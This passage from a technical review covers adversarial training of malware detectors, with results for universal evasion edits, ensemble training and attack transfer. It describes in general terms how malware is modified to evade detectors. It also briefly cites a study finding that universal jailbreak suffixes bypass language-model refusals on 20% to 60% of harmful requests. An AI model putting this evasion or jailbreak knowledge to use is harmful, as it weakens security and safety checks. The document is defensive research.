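
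When few attacked examples could be made, training with weaker attacks made models more robust. For the patch attack, searching more thoroughly for the most damaging position during training led to higher error under attack afterwards. This is the opposite of catastrophic overfitting, in which training with a weak attack leaves the model vulnerable to stronger ones.

The result applies only partly to a defender who has few attacked programs. Clarysse and colleagues reduced the whole training set, whereas a malware defender may have five attacked samples and hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones, from which the detector can still learn which features to use. The kind of attack also matters. Appending harmless bytes leaves the malicious code in the file for the detector to find, but encrypting that code would hide it, which is closer to a directed attack. Against encryption, a defender with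 a small dataset would have more reason to check whether adversarial training beats ordinary training.

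## Training on one change that fools many malicious inputs

A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many inputs, so searching for one can expose weaknesses that those inputs share. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware* (Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) applied such changes to real malware and trained detectors on the modified samples. For an Android detector, this training cut the success rate of a white-box attack from 99.5% to about 20%. It also reduced the share of unmodified malware the detector caught by about 3 percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

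### Measuring how widely a change works

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea for images. They looked for a change $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\lVert v\rVert_p\le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\tau$$

The first condition keeps the change small. The second requires the predicted label $\hat k$ to change on at least a share $1-\tau$ of the images drawn from a distribution $\mu$. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. If the current $v$ doesn't change an image's label, it finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to $v$, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. On six networks, changing each pixel by at most 10 (on a scale of 0 to 255) altered the label for 78% to 94% of new images.

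For malware, Labaca-Castro and colleagues use the *universal evasion rate* (UER):

$$\mathrm{UER}(\delta)=\frac{\big|\{x\in X:\ \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)\neq y\}\big|}{|X|}$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the detector's score for class $c$, $y$ is the correct label and $X$ is a set of malicious inputs. In the experiments with edited programs, $X$ contains only malware that the detector catches before the edit, so each error is an evasion caused by the edit. The "one change" in these experiments is the edit itself, regardless of which side-effect features it switches on in each program.

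Attacks can be more or less universal. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that most attack suffixes optimised for a single harmful request to a language model worked on more than 2% of the requests tested. The strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

A high success rate means little if the changed inputs could not exist. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) therefore count a success only when the changed input fools the model and also satisfies the rules of its domain, such as the relation between debt and income in a loan application. Their search for such changes was at least 45 times faster than the fastest earlier method in their comparison, which would help a defender who needs many changes. But the rules must be differentiable functions of the features, and the requirement that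 a program still runs is not. Labaca-Castro and colleagues instead checked this by running each edited Windows program in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software.

### Weak for one program, cheap for many

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, treat the search for a universal change as maximising an average loss. Comparing this with the inner step of ordinary adversarial training shows why such a change tends to be weak:

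$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\;\;\le\;\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i}\;L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

The attacker must use the same change for every input on the left, but can choose a separate change for each input on the right. The right side is never smaller, because the attacker could still choose the same change every time. With the four-feature detector and its three malicious programs, the best shared pair of features (1 and 2) gives an average loss of 1.69, while choosing the best pair for each program gives 1.83. The difference comes entirely from malware A, which already has feature 1.

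Maximising the average has a side effect that matters for training. It favours features 1 and 2, which fail on A, over features 2 and 3, which fool all three programs but have an average loss of just 0.82. The large losses on B and C outweigh the failure on A. Shafahi and colleagues deal with this by capping the loss on each input at a value $\beta$, so that no single input can dominate:

$$\hat L=\min\{L,\beta\}$$

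With a cap of 0.69 in the small example, features 1 and 2 score 0.58 and features 2 and 3 score 0.69, so the search picks the second pair, which fools all three. Labaca-Castro and colleagues avoid the problem on Android by maximising the UER directly.

How much weaker a shared change is than one tailored to each input depends on the domain. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, universal attacks typically change pixels by up to 10, whereas Shafahi and colleagues note that a change of 2 is often enough when the attacker can tailor it to the image. In malware, the feature-space results below show that the gap can almost disappear.

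Once an attacker has found a change that fools the model on many inputs, they can attack another input just by applying it. The search may need few inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a change from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it fooled one network on more than 30% of new images. Reuse is attractive to criminals who sell disguised malware as a service, because one search can serve many customers. A defender can likewise use one search to make many training examples.

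### Universal changes to malware features

Labaca-Castro and colleagues began in feature space, without building any programs. Their Android data came from 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps, described by DREBIN features. For Windows they used SLEIPNIR, which covers 19,696 benign and 34,995 malicious programs. Each SLEIPNIR feature records whether a program uses a certain system function. They trained a logistic regression model and a neural network on each dataset and let an attacker add up to 20 features.

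The input-specific attack chose the most effective features for each malicious program, while the universal attack chose one list of features by their average effect. With 20 features, both attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both models on both collections, even though that is only 0.4% of the Android features and 0.09% of the Windows ones.

Against logistic regression, the two attacks gave almost identical results. Malware rarely contains the features that most strongly indicate benign software, so both attacks usually add the same ones. The exceptions are programs like malware A, which already has one of these features. A universal change can therefore come close to the worst case for most malicious inputs, and it takes far less work to apply. The experiment slightly favours the universal attack because the researchers chose its features using the same malware they tested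 it on.

Two other papers found reused changes to be much less effective. *StratDef* (2022) tested 1,541 Android and 2,217 Windows adversarial examples that shared their set of changes with other examples. Most of the detectors still classified over 90% of them correctly, which the paper attributes to a larger share of weaker examples. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) also reports much lower average evasion from reused changes, though two of the defences it tested remained fairly easy to evade. Both papers took changes that happened to recur among existing attacks and tested them mostly on defended detectors. Labaca-Castro and colleagues instead searched for widely effective changes and attacked undefended models. A defender who wants useful training examples has to search for changes that work widely, because a change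 is not strong just because it is reused.

### Universal edits to working programs

The next step was to make edits that produce real programs. For Android, Labaca-Castro and colleagues extracted 1,395 pieces of code from benign apps that they could insert into malicious ones. They chose a sequence of these pieces greedily. At each step, they tried every piece on all the detected malware in a set of apps held out for the search and kept the piece that raised the UER most. They stopped after ten insertions, or earlier if every app evaded detection or no piece raised the UER further.

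They then tested the sequence on 4,503 malicious apps not used in the search. A single insertion got 4,413 of them (98%) past the linear DREBIN detector, and two insertions got all of them past. On their own, 5% of the pieces reached a UER of at least 90%, while 46% stayed below 10%. But an attacker hardly needed the search, because sequences of five randomly chosen pieces had a median UER above 90%.

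Windows programs were harder to work with. The target was a set of decision trees trained on 300,000 benign and 300,000 malicious programs from the EMBER collection. EMBER contains only feature vectors, so the researchers added 1,100 real malicious programs, using 100 for the search and 1,000 for testing. They had ten kinds of edit, such as adding unused content or compressing the file. They could not calculate in advance how an edit would change the features, so they had to make each edited program and run it. Trying ten edits on 100 programs at each of four steps required 4,000 edited programs.

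The best sequence of four edits got 298 (30%) of the 992 usable test programs past the detector. Longer sequences were not always better, because edits can break a program. Adding one unsuitable edit to a good pair left 301 programs broken, compared with an average of 33 for the other sequences.

### Training on the universal edits

The defence starts from the same search. The Windows version most closely fits a defender who can make few attacked programs, and it has five steps:

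1. Search for effective sequences of edits on the small set of 100 real malicious programs.
2. Compare the features before and after the attack, and calculate for each feature the probability that the attack changes it.
3. During training, draw random changes from these probabilities and apply them to the feature vectors of other malware. This step needs no new programs.
4. Retrain the detector on benign programs, unmodified malware and the attacked feature vectors, keeping the two kinds of malware in equal numbers.
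5. Reset the alarm threshold to a 1% false positive rate and measure how much unmodified malware the detector still catches. Then search for new universal edits against the retrained detector.

The second step is a rough approximation. It treats each feature as changing independently, although a real edit changes groups of features together.

The Android version can use fresh attacks because a neural network trains in small batches. During the last few passes through the data, Labaca-Castro and colleagues attack the partly trained network at the start of each batch. They look for the sequence of insertions that gets most of the batch's detected malware past the network, then apply it to half of the malicious apps. They know in advance which features each piece of code switches on, so a search like this can work on feature vectors without rebuilding every app.

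Both versions attack only malware and leave half of it unmodified, so that the detector still learns to recognise ordinary malware.

The table gives the results for the Android neural network. Its last two columns show the UER of a new white-box search against each trained detector, after one insertion and after ten. For comparison, the researchers also trained detectors on attacks made purely in feature space, which could add up to 20 or 40 features.

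| Training | True positive rate at 1% false positives | UER, 1 insertion | UER, 10 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0% | 78.8% | 99.5% |
| Feature space, 20 features, half of malware attacked | 87.2% | 46.9% | 89.2% |
| Feature space, 40 features, half attacked | 87.7% | 18.4% | 66.6% |
| Feature space, 40 features, all attacked | 34.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Universal edits, last pass only | 87.4% | 5.3% | 53.5% |
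| Universal edits, last 3 passes | 87.1% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| Universal edits, last 5 passes | 87.2% | 1.7% | 20.4% |

Training on universal edits made detectors much more robust than training on feature-space attacks did, and it reduced ordinary detection by nearly the same amount. The one detector that did better under attack missed about two thirds of unmodified malware. Three passes worked as well as five, so a defender may need attacked examples only near the end of training.

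Labaca-Castro and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that training on universal edits targets weaknesses an attacker can really use, while feature-space training has to cover large regions that no working program can reach. The size of the training changes does not explain the advantage. In the attack on the linear detector, the most effective single insertions changed about 19 features on average, close to the 20 that one of the feature-space defences allowed. Yet one insertion still evaded that defence 46.9% of the time, against 1.6% for the detector trained on universal edits for three passes.

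The 20% UER and the 3-point drop in true positive rate come from different decision rules. The UER, as defined above, uses the class with the higher score, while the true positive rate uses the threshold for 1% false alarms, so multiplying the two rates would not give the share of all malware caught at that threshold.

### Where the defence costs more or works less well

The linear DREBIN detector gained much less. After five passes of the same training, ten insertions still got 82.6% of the malware past it, and its true positive rate had fallen from 85.5% to 76.1%. A single insertion succeeded only 17.4% of the time. The weakness may have moved to other features, as it did in the four-feature example, leaving enough of them for a longer sequence of insertions to exploit.

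The Windows detector became very robust but caught less unmodified malware. In the comparison of defences, the UER of four-edit sequences fell from 34.6% to 0.1% after training, while the true positive rate on unmodified malware, at 1% false positives, fell from 98.2% to 79.7%. (The paper's text describes the 79.7% as an area under a curve, but the results table lists it as the true positive rate.) Labaca-Castro and colleagues attribute this drop to the decision trees, which do not train in batches and so cannot adjust gradually to new attacks. The independence assumption may also contribute, since it can produce combinations of features that no real attack would cause.

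The main result needs qualifying because the low-compute Windows method, which learned from attacks on 100 programs, lowered ordinary detection by more than 18 points. The Android method lowered it by only 3 points but ran a new search for every batch. Those searches were practical because adding code to an Android app has predictable effects on its features.

### A patch for known changes

Labaca-Castro and colleagues describe the defence as "patching" weaknesses that attackers can exploit with a known toolkit, and say they cannot guarantee robustness to other changes. Their test attacker was adaptive in that it searched again after training with full access to the new detector, but it chose from the same pieces of code and used the same greedy method. The result of about 20% therefore shows how well the detector resists new combinations of known insertions, but not how it would handle a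 new kind of edit.

In a project summary with the same title as the paper, Muñoz-González and Labaca-Castro suggest applying the method again whenever someone discovers new edits. This could work like software security updates, though the defender would stay exposed to each new edit until it became known. They also argue that the patch makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to find new edits or disguise each program individually with longer sequences of edits, which are more likely to break it.

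The detector may also have learned to recognise the inserted code as a sign of the attack. The code came from benign apps, which should discourage this, but the tests cannot completely rule it out because every test attack used code from the same collection.

The paper leaves two kinds of attack for later work, those that transfer from another model and those that choose edits separately for each program. The second matters more here because a universal change may be weak for any single input. Experiments on images give some idea of how much stronger separately chosen changes can be.

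### Universal adversarial training for images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the simplest form of the defence in 2016. They computed ten universal perturbations for a trained network, then trained it for five extra passes with a randomly chosen one added to about half of the images. A new universal perturbation computed against the updated network fooled 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the extra training. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on the first.

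Shafahi and colleagues replaced the fixed pool with a single perturbation that changes throughout training. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

Each training step first adjusts the network to reduce the loss on a batch perturbed by $\delta$. It then moves $\delta$ in the direction that raises the average loss on that batch, and pulls it back within the limit $\varepsilon$. The perturbation carries over to the next batch, so it improves gradually and never needs a search from scratch. This method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, while training on seven-step PGD attacks takes about four times as much as this method.

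On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8, they measured the following accuracies:

| Training | Unmodified images | Universal attack | PGD attack on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |

Universal training gave the best protection against universal attacks and kept most of the accuracy on unmodified images. It was much less effective than PGD training against attacks tailored to each image. A malware defender would probably see some gap too, although it may be smaller where tailored and universal changes are nearly the same.

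Universal training compares more favorably with training on the fast gradient sign method, which tailors its single step to each image and takes about as much computation. The network trained with that method misclassified every image under PGD. It classified 95.2% of images correctly under the attack it was trained on, which is better than it did on unmodified images and suggests that it had learned to recognize traces of the attack. This is less likely with a shared perturbation, because images of every class carry the same change, so the change cannot reveal the label. That protection is lost when the attack modifies only malware, because then only malicious files carry the change.

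A network can resist universal attacks without resisting tailored ones. When Shafahi and colleagues updated the perturbation with a different optimiser, Adam, accuracy under universal attack was almost the same, at 91.6%, but accuracy under PGD, a tailored attack, dropped to 2.6%. Universal training had an advantage on larger problems such as ImageNet, where they knew of no network that could resist tailored attacks with pixel changes of up to 10. With changes of that size, universal training raised one network's accuracy under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images from 56.4% to 49.5%.

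Training on tailored attacks also protects against universal ones, as the last row of the CIFAR-10 table shows. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) calls ordinary adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal attacks, but reports that it reduces accuracy on unmodified inputs more than necessary. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that a single perturbation affects some classes more than others and leaves the trained network unevenly robust. Using a separate perturbation for each class improved both accuracy on unmodified inputs and robustness to universal attacks. Malware detection has only one class to attack, but a single perturbation might similarly affect some malware families more than others.

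### Recent alternatives to a fixed perturbation

*The Power of Many* (2025) also prepares the attack in advance, but it doesn't apply the same change to every input. It trains a separate network that can then generate a perturbation for any image in a single pass, so most of the attack's computation happens before the classifier's training begins. "Universal" here means that the generator is meant to work against many models. Using a similar generator for malware would still require a way to turn its output into working programs.

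Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compared several ways to repair an already trained image network. They tested attacks that push images towards a class the attacker chooses. Before any repair, these attacks succeeded 79.4% of the time on average. The first three rows below are averages over six networks, and the last covers seven.

| Examples used in the repair | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy on unmodified images |
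|---|---|---|
| Ten ready-made universal perturbations | 22.3% | None |
| PGD on each image, any wrong class | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| PGD on each image, aimed at the attacker's class | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
| Low-entropy images | 2.8% | −2 points |

Ten stored perturbations thus worked better than fresh PGD attacks aimed at any wrong class, without reducing ordinary accuracy. However, Sun and colleagues made the defender's task easier by assuming that the defender knew which class the attacker was aiming for. They also appear to have tested the same attack perturbations before and after the repair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for a new perturbation after training and counted any change of label as a success, which probably explains much of the difference between their 76.2% and Sun and colleagues' 22.3%.

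The low-entropy images in the last row are weak examples of a different kind. Sun and colleagues noticed that a universal perturbation makes a few internal features dominate the network's decision. They measured this with the entropy of a layer,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the layer's activity that belongs to neuron $k$, after a rescaling that makes the shares add up to 1. Entropy is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. To make training examples, they changed each image slightly so as to lower this entropy, then trained on the result with the correct label. The method does not look for an error at all, and it needs no universal perturbation and no knowledge of the attacker's target. It used at most 5% of the original training data. Across four other methods of making universal perturbations, average attack success after the repair was between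 0.9% and 2.9%.

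## Training on examples that fool several detectors

A defender can look for a single attacked program that fools many detectors. If detectors with different designs all miss the same program, that program probably exploits something common in the data rather than a quirk of one network. Training on it should help against malware that attackers prepared using a different detector. A version of this idea works well against transferred attacks on images, but the case is weaker for malware because attacks often fail to transfer between detectors.

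### Making one input fool several models

The direct method is to attack all the models together. Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*, attack a weighted average of the models' outputs:

$$F(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k f_k(x),\qquad \sum_k a_k=1$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the output of model $k$ and $a_k$ is its weight. An attacker can also average the losses and search for

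$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,L\big(f_k(x+\delta),y\big)$$

A joint example can never do more damage to model $k$ than the best attack on that model alone, because both are chosen from the same allowed changes, but the joint example has to work against all the models at once. It is therefore usually weak against each individual model.

Suppose a second detector uses the four features from the earlier example but has the weights in reverse order: −0.5, −1, −2 and −3. Malware B scores 3 on both detectors, and the attacker may add two features.

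| Features added to B | Score on first detector | Score on second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.5 | −2 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The best attack on either detector fails on the other. Adding features 1 and 4 evades both, but by a much smaller margin. A search that averages the logistic losses would miss this attack because adding features 1 and 2 gives a higher average loss, 1.16 compared with 0.97. A large loss on one detector outweighs modest losses on both, as it did in the search for universal changes. A search that averages the scores instead picks features 1 and 4.

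Another method is to attack one detector and keep only the examples that also fool the others. This is simple but can mean discarding nearly all the attacked examples. In *MultiEvasion*, Liu, Sun and colleagues ran existing attacks on MalConv with 200 malicious programs, then tested the results on FireEyeNet, a second neural network that reads raw bytes. The best attacks fooled MalConv more than 99% of the time, but at most 5.6% of the programs fooled both detectors, so a defender who could make only 100 attacked programs would keep at most five or six.

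Liu and colleagues therefore filter the changes instead of the finished programs. For each byte that can change without breaking the program, they compute the change $r_1$ that would help against the first detector and the change $r_2$ that would help against the second. They then apply

$$r=\begin{cases}\max(r_1,r_2) & \text{if both are positive}\\ \min(r_1,r_2) & \text{if both are negative}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

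If the detectors indicate the same direction for changing a byte, the attack uses the larger of the two changes. Otherwise, it leaves the byte unchanged.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The first well-known defence of this kind used transferred examples to fix a fault in single-step training, which can teach a network to defeat the training attack without becoming robust. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trace the fault to a loss that curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient step produces only a weak attack. For one ImageNet network trained on single-step attacks, adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error under attack from 26.6% to 64.8%.

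Their remedy was to take some of the attacks from other networks, which the training cannot alter. It works as follows:

1. Choose one or more networks that already perform the same task, and keep their parameters fixed.
2. Compute the attack gradients of these fixed networks for the whole training set. This can happen once, before training, so that every later pass reuses the results.
3. For each batch, pick at random either a fixed network or the network in training.
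4. Replace half the images in the batch with single-step adversarial examples made against the chosen network, and keep the correct labels.
5. Update the network in training on the mixed batch.

The table shows error rates on ImageNet, so lower is better. The last column gives the error rate under the worst of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Unmodified images | White-box single-step attack | Worst black-box attack |
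|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

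Ensemble training cut the worst black-box error by about 7 points compared with ordinary adversarial training. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped, and it made the white-box single-step attack more effective because fewer batches used examples made by attacking the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from making examples on networks other than the one being trained, and only a little from the variety of those networks, which is encouraging for a defender who can use only a few.

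The method gave no real protection against stronger white-box attacks. Multi-step attacks and single-step attacks with the random start succeeded about as often as they did against ordinary single-step adversarial training. In a 2017 competition where attackers could not see the defences, the Inception ResNet v2 network ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round. Researchers now use the method mainly as a baseline, and later ensemble defences have done better against transferred attacks.

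Tramèr and colleagues also give a bound for attackers who use a new source model. Let $\mathcal A_1,\dots,\mathcal A_k$ be the distributions of attacked inputs used in training, and let $\mathcal A^*$ be the distribution that a future attacker produces. If training uses $N$ attacked examples, then with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

$$R(h,\mathcal A^*)\;\le\;\hat R(h,\mathcal A_{\text{train}})+\mathrm{disc}(\mathcal A_{\text{train}},\mathcal A^*)+2\mathcal R_N+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\zeta)}{N}}\right)$$

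The left side is the expected loss of model $h$ on the future attack, and $\hat R$ is its average loss on the training attacks. The discrepancy term is small when any two models agree about as often under the future attack as under the training attacks. The term $\mathcal R_N$ measures how easily this type of model can fit random noise, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. With only a few attacked programs, the last two terms are large, so the bound gives only a weak guarantee.

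### Training only on attacks against public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, stopped attacking the model in training altogether. They assume an attacker who downloads a public model, attacks it and hopes the result transfers. This attacker cannot train a substitute or send the target many queries. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}),y\big)\Big]$$

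where $x_{\text{adv},i}$ is a version of the image attacked on public model $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight of that attack. There is no inner maximisation over changes, because all the attacked images exist before training starts.

Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, training to withstand image corruptions, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel ($\ell_\infty$), and adversarial training with a limit on the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$). The defender starts with any model from the ordinary group and the most robust model from each of the other three, makes PGD attacks on them, and trains a model on the attacked images. The defender then tests the trained model against attacks from every public model. If another model in the same group produces a stronger attack than the chosen one, the defender switches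 to it. CIFAR-10 needed no replacement. CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet needed one replacement each, and used only three groups because public $\ell_2$ models were hard to find.

For each dataset, they tested 11 attack methods on 24 public models (264 combinations) and reported accuracy under the most successful combination. Each cell below gives accuracy on unmodified images, then accuracy under attack.

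| Dataset | No defence | Best white-box adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

Training used only three or four of the 264 combinations. Accuracy against the most damaging of all 264 was lower than accuracy against those used in training by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Transferred attacks evidently have a lot in common, which fits the earlier counts of shared directions.

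The choice of sources mattered more than their number. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell by 5.2 points without the ordinary model, 8.0 without the $\ell_\infty$ model, 28.5 without the $\ell_2$ model and 31.7 without the corruption-trained model. Picking a random model from each group gave 77.3% on average, and picking the groups at random as well gave 62.9%, which is worse than white-box adversarial training. Using 8, 12 or all 24 models instead of four added only about a point.

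The method of combining the stored attacks mattered less. *CARE* (2024), a study of defences for security applications, lists "Max" and "Avg" strategies among the later forms of ensemble adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues tried similar options. On CIFAR-10, training on the most damaging stored attack at each step gave 87.0%, training on all of them gave 86.8%, and picking one at random gave 88.6%. On ImageNet, picking at random gave 58.6%, while giving more weight to attacks with a higher current loss gave the 63.0% shown in the table.

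Reusing examples also saves computation. With 50 passes through the data, PubDef took about half as long as white-box adversarial training. Most of that time was spent making the attacks, which a defender does only once. For each image, training used four attacked versions from each source. With only one version, performance fell by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. But each source still supplied an attacked version of every training image, so the experiments support reusing examples but don't establish that a few hundred are enough.

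PubDef fails against attacks outside its assumptions. A white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. A black-box attack that sent 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.3% for white-box adversarial training. Adding random noise to the inputs recovered most of the lost accuracy. An attacker who trains a private substitute model might also succeed.

Both defences made each attacked training image from a single source model and got variety by mixing sources, so neither trained on joint examples. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked PubDef with examples made jointly on four public models, accuracy was 91.7%, which means the joint attack lowered accuracy less than the strongest single-source attack. The main argument for training on joint examples is therefore that, when few finished programs can be made, one that fools three detectors may be more useful than one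 that fools a single detector. These experiments did not test that.

### Do attacks transfer between malware detectors?

The image results depend on attacks transferring easily between models, which is much less certain for malware. Liu and colleagues' joint attack fooled MalConv and FireEyeNet together up to 99.5% of the time. When they added a third byte-reading network, AvastNet, the rate fell to 18.3% with a single-step attack and 24.4% with PGD. In all three cases, the attack changed 32% of the bytes the detectors read, or about 32,800 bytes.

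The joint attack was weaker than an attack on one detector when the edits were smaller. An existing method that changed 4% of the bytes evaded MalConv 93.9% of the time. The joint attack, in a run with small steps, changed the same number of bytes and evaded both networks at most 19.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues had full knowledge of every detector and had trained each one on only 1,400 programs, so an attacker may evade commercial products less often.

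In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attacked one detector at a time and found that the attacks transferred little to other detectors. Each table cell shows the share of malware that a detector caught before and after the attack. The figures from before the attack vary because each attack could process a different set of programs.

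| Detector attacked | Caught by MalConv | Caught by EMBER random forest | Caught by ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| EMBER random forest | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| ssdeep | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

Salman and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the different information each detector uses. MalConv reads a file's bytes in order. The random forest, a collection of decision trees, uses summaries such as how often each byte value occurs and which text strings the file contains. ssdeep computes a short fingerprint from successive chunks of the file and compares it with stored fingerprints of known malware. The attack on MalConv used displacement, which can mislead a network that reads bytes in order but barely affects the byte counts or most of the chunks.

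Some details of the experiment probably made transfer look rarer than it is. The stored fingerprints came from the same programs that Salman and colleagues then modified, so ssdeep only had to recognise altered copies of files it already had. The attack also stopped once it had fooled its target, which made the modified programs less likely to fool other detectors. When Salman and colleagues sent the modified malware to VirusTotal, noticeably fewer scanners flagged it than before, although for most programs at least half of the scanners still did.

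These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. Attacks made on MalConv alone rarely fooled FireEyeNet, even though both networks read the same bytes. The high rate appeared only when the attack had access to both networks and adjusted each byte to fool both. Sharing the same bytes did make this joint attack feasible. A joint attack also fooled MalConv together with a network that treats the bytes as a greyscale image, with a success rate of 96.4%.

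Attacks can also fail to transfer between detectors that use the same features. Hu and colleagues gave several Android detectors the same 10,000 DREBIN features and the same training data. A joint attack on three simple models fooled a neural network in 96% of cases. When they added a similar neural network to the joint attack, the rate fell to 55%. The joint attacks fooled a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest gap between the classes, only 17% to 19% of the time, and the higher figure came from an attack that already included a model of the same type.

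Hu and colleagues conclude that simpler source models are safer. They also found that spreading an attack's influence evenly over many features raised the best transfer rate onto the neural network from 96% to 98%, but lowered it when the attack could change only a few features. They attacked feature lists and did not build the matching apps.

None of these three malware studies trained a detector on the transferred examples. Salman and colleagues found that a separate classifier could distinguish programs displaced to fool MalConv from the originals, with a true positive rate of 99.8% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. A detector trained on displaced malware might therefore learn to detect the displacement itself.

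### Adversarially trained models as sources of attacks

PubDef worked much better when its sources included robust models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) offer a possible reason in *Defense That Attacks*. They applied adversarial training to 36 image architectures, then tested how well attacks transferred from eight source models to 16 larger target models. Half of the models in each group were adversarially trained. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, so lower numbers mean the attacks transferred better.

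| Source of the attack | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary model | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained source models produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target, especially on targets that were also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues suggest that these models rely on broad features, such as the shape of an animal's head and legs, which other models also use. An attack on an ordinary model may disturb only fine texture that matters to that model. This explanation is less secure than the transfer result because it is based on a visual comparison of a few images.

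The attacks were also large. They changed pixels by up to 16, whereas the adversarial training had covered changes of up to 2.

Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite in 2017. Single-step attacks made on an ordinary Inception v3 network caused a 39.2% error rate on another network, compared with 31.1% for attacks made on the adversarially trained version. This is probably because the adversarially trained network had learned to weaken single-step attacks. Awad and colleagues used a different training method and a multi-step attack. A hardened model is therefore a good source of attacks only if its gradients still lead to strong ones, which a defender can check by comparing a single-step attack on it with a multi-step one.

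This suggests that a malware defender might make some of the training examples using a detector that has already had adversarial training. It also suggests caution about publishing such a detector, since attackers could use it to make their own examples. Both suggestions extrapolate from results on images.

### Choosing the source models

The following rule adapts PubDef's selection method to malware. It is a reasonable starting point, but still needs testing on working programs.

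1. List the detectors that an attacker could plausibly obtain. Group them first by what they take as input, such as raw bytes, computed features or file fingerprints, and then by how their makers trained them. For malware, the input probably matters more.
2. Make a small trial batch of attacked programs on one detector from each group, and run it on the detector you want to protect. Spend most of the remaining budget on the groups whose attacks get through.
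3. Where possible, include both an ordinary detector and one that has had multi-step adversarial training. If several ordinary detectors are available, try the simplest first.
4. Train on the results, then attack the trained detector from other members of each group. If one of them does more damage than the chosen source, use it instead. Keep a few detectors out of this process for the final test.
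5. Use joint attacks for detectors that read similar input, and only when the number of finished programs is the main limit. Joint attacks need larger edits and take longer for each program.
6. If attackers might get hold of the protected detector itself, make some of the examples directly against it. Transferred examples alone gave PubDef no protection in that case.

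## Training on cheaper versions of a strong attack

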